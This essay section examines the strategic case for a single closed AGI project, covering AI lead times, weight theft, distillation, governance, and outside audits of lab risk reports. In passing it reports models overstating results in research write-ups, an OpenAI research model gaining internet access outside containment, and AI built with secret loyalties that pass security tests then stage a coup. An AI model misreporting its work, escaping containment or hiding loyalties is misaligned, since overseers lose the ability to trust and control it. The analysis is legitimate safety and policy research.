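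One way to test whether AI favours attackers would be to repeat AISI's test with an AI defending the network. Researchers could start with the same model on both sides, then give the attacker a newer one and measure how much extra computing power the defender needed to hold out. If two or three times as much was enough across successive generations of models, defenders with more computing power could probably cope with a somewhat more capable attacker. If a defender with a hundred times as much still lost, the claim that AI favours attackers would look much stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded in AISI's test, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, which hints that a modest gain in ability can matter a lot. But that comparison involved no defender, and a single network can exaggerate the difference between two models if its difficulty falls between their abilities.

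The same experiment could measure how much caution handicaps a defending AI. Researchers could require one defender to ask permission before any drastic step and let another act freely. If the cautious defender did almost as well, that would weaken the argument that aligned systems must lose because they are careful.

The balance between attackers and defenders also depends on whether new AI models keep finding serious flaws in software that earlier models have searched thoroughly. If they find fewer and fewer, defenders are moving towards the bottom of Garfinkel and Dafoe's table. If each generation finds as many as the last, the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited, and whoever has the newest model will be able to break in.

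Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence may come when criminals can use open models as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If the NCSC still found that good practice stopped nearly every attack, that would be evidence that defenders can keep up when capable AI is widely available. If attackers began breaching well-run networks with previously unseen methods, that would be evidence that the defenders' present advantage came mostly from having weaker opponents.

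## How long a lead lasts and whether secrets can be kept

Criminals might have an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by the spring of 2027. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model stays on its developer's computers and customers can only send it requests.

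Gaps like this are the best available evidence on the window link. Evaluators regularly measure how far apart today's developers are, but nobody can measure the first AGI developer's lead before AGI exists.

### The leading American companies

Epoch AI puts models on a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the single ability score that best fits each model's results. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into months.

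The lead among the American companies changes hands quickly. On Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by less than a point on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook Gemini two weeks later. In late April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had about 159 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 156. That difference equals just under three months of progress, but the uncertainty range on each score is about 11 points wide, so it is unclear which model was ahead.

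### China and the open models

The American lead over China has been longer. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reflects the reaction. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the model's hacking and found it well behind the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest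 American models reached step 28 or 29. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

AISI had already estimated how far open models were behind closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It matched each open model with a closed one that performed about equally well and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, which AISI gives less weight because it had fewer of them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

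CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's general ability equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. An earlier CAISI evaluation put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) bases its estimate for open models in general on the ECI.

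The choice of test can change the estimated length of a lead severalfold. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) measured Kimi K3 using a preliminary ECI score and an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to short coding jobs and tasks for AI agents.

| Source | What the estimate compares | Months behind |
|---|---|---:|
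| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | about 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI saw it narrow for hacking, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that it had widened slightly for general ability since October 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying American models.

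### Looking back and looking ahead

Each figure in the table gives the time since the leader reached the follower's present ability. A project that had just built an AGI would instead need to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present ability. That time is usually harder to estimate and can be much longer.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60, so open models still had nine points to climb. Similarly, Edwards and Emberson's four-month lag corresponds to a difference of 8 ECI points. A follower that improved as fast as the frontier has been improving would need about seven months to cover that.

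scaling01 made a forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected users in April 2026. The blogger estimated its ECI score at 161 and extended the trend for Chinese models until it reached that level. The central estimate was March 2027, 11 months after the launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave a little under nine months. These forecasts assume that recent trends continue, and the score for Mythos Preview is itself a conversion from Anthropic's own version of the index.

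Leads measured from public releases also leave out the time a company has a model before releasing it. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate probably understates the gap when closed laboratories are holding back better models.

#### The measured leads in the time budget

None of the measured leads is as long as the 18 months the builders needed in the earlier example. They needed 12 months to make the system safe and 6 to carry out the pivotal act.

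| Lead | Months | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI over Anthropic, April 2026 | about 3 | 15 |
| Closed models over open ones, looking back | 4 | 14 |
| Mythos Preview over Chinese models, forecast | 11 | 7 |
| Longest American lead over China since 2023 | 14 | 4 |

If the builders had an 11-month lead and needed six months for the act, they would have five months for safety work, less than half of Yudkowsky's minimum. The first row matters only if the runner-up is careless. If the American companies all held back, the next careless developer might be Chinese, or anyone with a good open model and enough chips to train it further.

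The measurements support the argument's claim that the first AGI builder has a limited window before others catch up, but they count against the plan that MIRI built on that claim. If AGI arrives with the industry arranged as it is now, that window would probably be less than a year. The plan would then need a project with an unusual lead, as Yudkowsky always said, or safety work that goes much faster than he expects.

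### Why a gap in scores may not be a gap in reaching AGI

A test stops separating models once they all do well on it. Caixin Global (2026) reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 per cent apart, citing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). CAISI's results show that such a figure may mean little. On one set of school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.

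Developers can also train for public tests, deliberately or because the questions end up in their data. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, but scaling01 noticed that they included no tests of hacking, biology or very long documents, and little serious mathematics. A rival's announcement is therefore weak evidence that it has caught up.

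High scores don't guarantee useful work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it would expect of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. One company may take much longer than another to find what the models still lack.

These problems mostly suggest that the leader is further ahead than the scores imply, but the true gap could also be shorter. If the last step to AGI turned out to be one simple idea, a follower who learned it could catch up in the time it takes to run the training. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained them, though selling them showed competitors that there was a secret to find. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable open model, only four months later,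 in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was at its smallest around then.

### What happens as AI gets cheaper

The length of a lead determines when the next group will arrive, but the danger also depends on how many groups follow. The price of using AI has been falling very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold each year on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) gives the equivalent quarterly fall, about 47 per cent.

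In one of their examples, OpenAI's model o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, about 750 times less. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a research paper, examines the same question with Epoch's data. It lists earlier estimates of how fast prices fall, which range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

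This is the price of *running* a model. The computing needed to *train* one falls more slowly, by about two-thirds a year on the estimate that MIRI's treaty uses. After two years, training a model of given ability would take about a ninth of the computing, while a 13-fold annual fall in price would make running one 169 times cheaper.

The difference matters most after a theft. Suppose that running an AGI costs $100 million a month when its builders finish it. Only a government or a very large company could make much use of a stolen copy. If the whole trend applied to the stolen system, running it two years later would cost about $600,000 a month, which thousands of organisations could afford. But some of the saving comes from new, smaller models, so to get the full saving a thief would have to shrink the stolen system or train a cheaper one from it. Still, the builders would have to guard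 the weights against more and more potential users for as long as the system remained dangerous.

Using data from 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. An AGI might need far more hardware. But if it followed the same pattern, people outside the laboratories would have something similar in less than two years, even if the builders had a two-year lead over the next laboratory.

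### Would automated research widen the lead?

The main reason to expect future leads to last longer is that AI may take over AI research. The leader would have the best models for doing that research, and they would help it build still better ones, while its rivals relied on people and weaker models.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and reaches a level at which its AI makes research five times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same level six months later, the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old speed. Measured at that speed, its lead has grown from six months to 30, perhaps enough for a pivotal act that would have been impossible against a close rival.

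But the follower now speeds up too. If it improves along the same path, it will reach each milestone six months after the leader did. The gap in ability has grown fivefold, but the lead is still six months, and the time budget depends on the lead in months. That lead grows only if something makes the follower move along the path more slowly than the leader did.

A shortage of chips could keep a follower behind. AI systems that do research need computers to run on and more for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese laboratory with the same model as an American one might therefore get much less research out of it. The leader could also use its system to hinder the follower, which would be a step towards the pivotal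 act.

Research may not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even with millions of artificial researchers, progress could depend on how well anyone can divide the work and combine the results. Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones to finish.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could do the inventive part of AI R&D. The researchers asked two models to devise a training method as good as one that people had recently invented and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still did not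 fully solve the task.

This is evidence that those two models could not replace the best human researchers, at least on one problem with a limited budget. It is weaker evidence about the newer models, because the test doesn't work on a model that already knows the answer. A laboratory can also speed up its research by having AI write the code and run the experiments while people choose the ideas. That advantage could already be growing without showing up in Epoch's test.

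Automation could help the closed project more by shortening the safety work than by lengthening the lead. If AI made alignment research five times faster, Yudkowsky's 12 months of safety work would take about two and a half. With six months added for the pivotal act, the total would be eight and a half months, which fits within an 11-month lead. This is the best case for the plan with the leads that companies have now. But it requires the builders to trust alignment research from a system they have not yet aligned. Overstated write-ups like those in Epoch's test would be especially dangerous in that research.

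### How secrets get out

#### Stolen weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
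| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project is that a major government could not routinely steal from it unnoticed, which is close to level 4. The builders would probably need level 5 during the year when they had an AGI they could not yet align, because stealing it would be some government's top priority.

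AI companies have aimed lower. Anthropic strengthened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. It left out sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically targeted the company, so the standard covered most but not all of level 3.

Better AI also makes every security level harder to maintain, because a level describes the attacker a laboratory can stop. AI laboratories have stronger defences than the network in AISI's Zero Energy test, but if a criminal group gains abilities that only states used to have, a laboratory that doesn't improve its defences will drop to a lower level.

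#### Departing and dishonest staff

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account over about a year, while he was involved with technology companies in China. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued another engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken secrets about its model Grok before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

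Neither case involved stealing a frontier model's weights, but Ding's shows that an insider can take valuable material from one of the world's most experienced technology companies for months without being caught. A rule against copying files also doesn't stop people from sharing what they remember. The need-to-know rules that Yudkowsky wanted would at least reduce how much any one person could take.

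#### Published ideas and accidents

Companies give away some of their lead on purpose, by publishing research or releasing weights, and some by mistake. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included much of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a routine public release. The company blamed human error. The leak did not include the underlying model's weights, so competitors learned about the tool's design but could not run Claude themselves.

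The damage from a mistake like this depends on what the company has stored where it could be exposed. Yudkowsky's rule that code should stay on machines with no outside connection would have prevented this one, but a company can't sell a programming tool from such a machine.

#### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a closed model without breaking in. In *distillation*, developers collect a strong model's answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Their model can gain some of the strong model's abilities for much less than it cost to develop them, although the developers don't get the original weights.

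In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. US science adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder thought the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 lent the accusation some support. Distillation might transfer the abilities users see every day but miss those a company blocks or rarely displays. The weak results could also have other explanations, such as Moonshot caring more about web pages than about hacking. scaling01 thinks distillation explains some recent Chinese progress but admits that nobody outside the companies knows how much.

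Because of distillation, current leads are a poor guide to how long a truly closed project's lead would last. Today's followers train on answers from models that the leaders sell. If an AGI project sold nothing, its rivals would have no answers to copy and might not know what was possible, so its lead could last longer than any in the tables. The project would also give up revenue from customers and would need a government or a very patient investor to pay for the chips.

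### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

A long lead is useful only if the people who have it are willing to slow down. Anthropic did something like this with Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could find and repair flaws in their software, and released Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, about nine weeks later. Defenders got a head start, and the company gave up some sales. But Anthropic kept developing more capable models in the meantime, whereas the closed project would have to stop if it had a system it couldn't control.

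In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, describes what the company changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

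These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes any delay impossible. OpenAI had no secure lead when it paused in September. It used the time to work on containment and still released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

The pauses also took little time. Eleven days is between 5 and 9 per cent of a lead of four to seven months, and about 3 per cent of the year that Yudkowsky thinks alignment would take. OpenAI was responding to a visible failure and had a definite set of repairs to make. The closed project's leaders would face a harder decision if their AGI seemed to be working well, nobody could say when the safety research would be finished, and a competitor was expected to have its own AGI in six months.

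A project could also lose some of its lead time without choosing to. If its leaders suspected a theft, they would have to assume that someone else might soon be running their system, and could feel forced to act before they were ready. A group of senior researchers might resign and start a rival company. The government might order the project to hand over the system, or to use it at once because of intelligence about China. A project with 18 months of work to do would therefore need a lead of more than 18 months, to leave time for emergencies it could not predict.

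## Who would hold command, and whether one project is better than several

Whether a project uses its lead to work on safety depends on who runs it and who can overrule them. Having only one project makes this more important, because nobody outside it would have a comparable system with which to resist bad leaders.

### What would change if the western projects merged

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research nonprofit Forethought, compares having one project with having several. By "centralising" they mean merging all the western projects or shutting down all but the leader. They assume AGI will arrive soon enough that only American and Chinese developers matter.

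A single project would have no western competitors to beat, though its own teams might still race one another. But competition also leads companies to look for faults in their rivals' systems and to publish safety research to appear responsible. Regulation could limit the worst of the racing. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect a merger to reduce racing in the West, but perhaps not by much.

They can't tell whether a single project would make the race with China better or worse. Pooling the West's chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause. China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing more aggressively or blockading Taiwan. A project that politicians had created to beat China might also find it hard to stop at the crucial moment, however long its lead. That would be a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal, which relies on the project both to win the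 race and to use its lead for safety.

One commenter thought a merger would mainly slow AI down, as happened to fusion power after one faction won most of the government money for a single type of reactor. Another replied that fusion probably became centralised because it was hard, not the other way round. If a merger did slow progress, it would give safety researchers more time but also shorten the lead over China.

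#### One target or several

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get more help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target, and it might not be smaller than the combined projects it replaced. Hadshar gives the example of the government replacing three companies of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, replied in a personal capacity with some invented figures. Suppose a thief has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. If there are three projects and the thief must divide the effort, the chance might fall to 33 per cent for each. The chance of robbing at least one is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 per cent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the thief's chance against each fell to about 21 per cent.

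Hadshar answered that security only has to be good enough, not the best possible. She expected the US government to be able to protect between two and five projects at level 4 on RAND's scale, and perhaps at level 5. If she is right, security is a weak reason to merge them, but it becomes a strong one if the government can manage level 5 for only one site.

#### More power in fewer hands

Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Rival companies have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also sell their best systems to compete, which gives the rest of the world access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best system for itself and would probably work more closely with the White House.

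The government could require a single project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it from buying media companies or lobbying politicians. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive, while a monopoly obeys a rule about access only as long as someone enforces it.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralising would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. They call the overall question very unclear, and say that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters more than the number of projects. Their guess also depends on their estimate of the risk of doom from misaligned AI, which they put below 10 per cent. They had not modelled how this risk compares with the risk of dictatorship. Someone who put the risk of doom at 50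 per cent could accept nearly all of their analysis and still want fewer projects.

### The urn argument

Scher thought they had missed an important argument for having fewer projects. He adapted Bostrom's image of people drawing inventions from an urn. Each new AGI is a ball, and some of the balls are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, which raises the chance that somebody draws a fatal one. This would be true even if nobody were racing. Racing makes it worse because hurried developers draw more often and make more of the balls dangerous.

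The argument depends on attack being easier than defence, since otherwise an aligned AGI could make later misaligned ones survivable. Scher thinks aligned AGIs could not protect everyone, even with similar resources. He argues that people are easy to kill, and that an AI might not even need to kill everyone if it could gain control by threatening the families of a few important people. He also notes that assassins have killed about 8 per cent of US presidents in office, despite their protection. Most of the defences he expects to work, such as destroying advanced computers or controlling who uses them, are forms of central control.

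Scher says people should take something like a 5 per cent risk of misalignment as few times as they have to. If five projects each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

Going from one project to five raises the risk from 5 to about 23 per cent. But this estimate depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

The projects might fail for the same reasons. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that the training method they all use is fatally flawed, and each project's own mistakes add a separate 1 per cent. The risk from one project is still about 5 per cent, but the risk that at least one of five fails is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99⁵, or about 9 per cent. If the whole danger came from the shared method, five projects would be no more dangerous than one. AI companies hire from the same small pool of researchers and train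 their models in similar ways, so some of the risk is surely shared.

A merged project might also be more dangerous than each of the companies it replaced, since it could have worse leaders or be under political orders to hurry. It would still be safer than the five companies together if its own risk stayed below 23 per cent, assuming the companies' risks were independent, or below 9 per cent if those risks were mostly shared.

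A pivotal act changes the sum as well. Suppose the five projects would finish one after another, and the first to align its AGI tries to stop the rest. If the first project succeeds at alignment and its act always works, nobody draws again, and the total risk is 5 per cent. If the act works only half the time and a failure leaves everyone else free to continue, the risk is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.95⁴) ≈ 0.14.

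| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|
| One project with a 5% risk | 5% |
| Five projects, independent risks | 23% |
| Five projects, mostly shared risks | 9% |
| One badly run project with a 25% risk | 25% |
| Five projects, the first always stops the rest | 5% |
| Five projects, the first stops the rest half the time | 14% |

The act could also be dangerous. If it always stopped the other projects but had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself, the total risk would be about 14.5 per cent.

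These figures show a tension in the argument for a closed project. The more reliable the pivotal act is, the less the starting number of projects matters, provided that they don't race or finish together. Someone who trusts the first-system link therefore needs the single-project link less. The urn argument is most useful to people who doubt that anyone could carry out the act.

Merging the western projects would also leave the Chinese ones separate. If there is a single Chinese project with the same independent 5 per cent risk, merging the five western companies would reduce the total risk from about 26 per cent to about 10. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal 2020) describes a situation where a very large number of people can build an unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. The merger would achieve much less in that situation, because thousands of other groups could still build an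 unsafe AGI.

#### Can one good project save the rest?

Davidson answered that one responsible laboratory might be enough to protect against the others. It could find and share a way to align AGI, prove by experiment that standard training produces AIs that seek power, or show that safe development can be profitable. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

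His example shows what the two sides disagree about. If each of five projects has an independent 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds and a 1 per cent chance that all five do. One success is enough if the solution spreads or its owner can protect everybody else, but all five must succeed if nobody shares a solution and one failure anywhere is fatal.

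Scher thought a shared solution to alignment would have a 75 per cent chance of meaningfully changing the risk. He put the chance at 30 per cent for experimental evidence and 20 per cent for better company practices. But sharing a solution would require companies to give competitors valuable secrets, and he had not seen companies compete to be safer. He later became more pessimistic because customers kept using OpenAI's o3 and similar models despite their obvious lies. Davidson agreed that this counted against his own view, but doubted that a government project would do much better by default. He had also become more worried about racing, and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

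Scher and Davidson use the word "centralisation" differently, which hides some agreement between them. Scher would use it for a regulator that decided who could train which models, while Davidson uses it only for one organisation with sole control of the technology. The urn argument supports Scher's regulator at least as well as it supports a merger, because the danger depends on how many risky systems people build, not on how many organisations build them. Five companies that needed a regulator's permission might draw from the urn only once between them, whereas a single project would draw five times if it trained five dangerous generations of AGI.

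### How a small group could seize power

Davidson and Hadshar's concern about dictatorship led to a longer report with Lukas Finnveden, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop it.

The report describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to the leader. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems, so that military robots would pass every security test and then carry out a coup years later. Or a few people could have exclusive access to an AI far better than any human at hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuasion, and use it to gain power gradually until nobody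 could resist them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

Only some of these safeguards would work with a single project. It could have rules and auditors, but a government couldn't buy from several independent suppliers. Secret loyalties would also be harder to find, because fewer outside experts would know how to look for them. But competition can also make this problem worse, because it gives a chief executive in a close race an excuse to skip the checks.

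The safeguards also conflict with the pivotal act. An AGI that refused to help anybody break the law or seize power would presumably refuse to destroy other countries' computers on its builders' orders. The builders would need to make an exception, and then prevent anyone from using that exception for a coup. They could hardly share the system with outsiders before the act, because the outsiders might leak it or object. To gain a veto over all further use of AGI, one group would need the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns against.

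The plan might still be better than the alternatives. If the offence link is true and nobody else can stop the other projects, even a serious risk of dictatorship might be better than near-certain extinction. But the demand for trustworthy command becomes much harder to satisfy, because the plan would have to remove many of the usual checks on powerful people when their power was greatest.

### Who has been in command so far

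OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board control of the company so that investors could not dictate what it did with AGI. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

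The board had the legal right to dismiss him but could not make the decision last. It could have let the employees leave, but it would have been left controlling an organisation with hardly any staff, while Microsoft hired the people who knew how to build the models. The dispute shows how quickly a board can lose practical control of an organisation while keeping legal control.

The 2023 dispute doesn't show whether the directors were right about Altman, and the same thing might not happen in a project that already had an AGI. The employees had power in 2023 because they were hard to replace. If an AGI could do their work, their threat to resign would matter much less, and whoever controlled the computers could ignore them. That might help either side in a dispute between a cautious board and a reckless chief executive.

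In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. The committee's legal powers are clearer than the board's were in 2023, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors initially also sat on the company board they were supposed to oversee.

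Anthropic tried another arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the right to choose most of its board. Under those terms, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. The trustees can still choose cautious directors, but those directors now have to answer to public shareholders, and investors' reaction to a pause will appear in the share price within minutes.

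Scher had asked Anthropic to prepare for this problem. AI companies raise money on the promise of large future profits, which makes a long pause very expensive. He wanted a public plan that settled who would decide to pause, how the company would survive financially, and what would happen to employees whose shares lost value. He also wanted investors to agree in advance to the possibility of a pause. He expected that when the time came, the evidence of danger would be messy and the commercial pressure intense.

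Leaders also need to know what people are doing with their system. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed an American air strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that had killed about 120 children. According to The Next Web, he said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Anthropic's model Claude had played. His statement shows that a company's chief executive may not know how the military uses its product, even in a case this serious. It isn't evidence that Claude contributed to the strike.

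A closed project that ran its AGI only on its own computers would have better records. If it handed the system to a military, it would face Amodei's problem. Aschenbrenner's chain of command would make someone in government legally responsible, but the people who understood the system's faults might then not be able to see what it was doing.

### Whether a closed project would find its own mistakes

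Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch bad leaders or bad engineering. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai argues that this was already a good reason to reject what he understands as MIRI's plan of about 2013 for a small team to build an AI that would reshape the world. Dai, a computer scientist, had argued against the idea since 2004.

Dai thinks some safety problems are "illegible", meaning hard for people to see or explain, so a small team could not expect to find them all. A careful team would never be confident enough to switch the system on, which would make the project pointless, and a team that switched it on anyway would be reckless. He also objected that the plan relied on the team's own untested moral philosophy and encouraged others to join the race, and that most of the world would have refused consent if asked.

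A commenter replied that these problems are unavoidable, because a large international project would also overlook illegible problems, rely on doubtful philosophy and give a few people enormous power. Another pointed out that MIRI never thought the plan was good, only that every other plan was worse, so listing the plan's faults was not enough. Dai would prefer to slow AI down and first find ways to make people more intelligent. Other commenters disputed how far MIRI had ever intended to build the system itself.

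Dai's dilemma applies less strongly to the limited AGI of MIRI's 2017 plan, which should have fewer ways to go wrong. It still applies, though, because even a limited AGI would have to work on the first critical try, and the people who had built it in secret would also decide whether to trust it.

#### An outside review

Anthropic has let outsiders examine some of its evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company had missed. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that for eleven months it had missed a gap in the classifiers that protect against chemical and biological misuse.

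METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

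The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

This is good evidence that reviewers with inside access can find weaknesses the public can't, but not that the review prevented a disaster. The same conclusion would be much less comforting about an AGI. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, that reassurance disappears as they improve.

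METR got more access for its next assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

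METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence.

Publishing the evidence would help other researchers check METR's reasoning for errors, which matters because METR and Anthropic were themselves very unsure how to interpret the evidence. But publishing it would also help competitors build dangerous systems sooner, which a project should prevent according to the organisation link of the argument.

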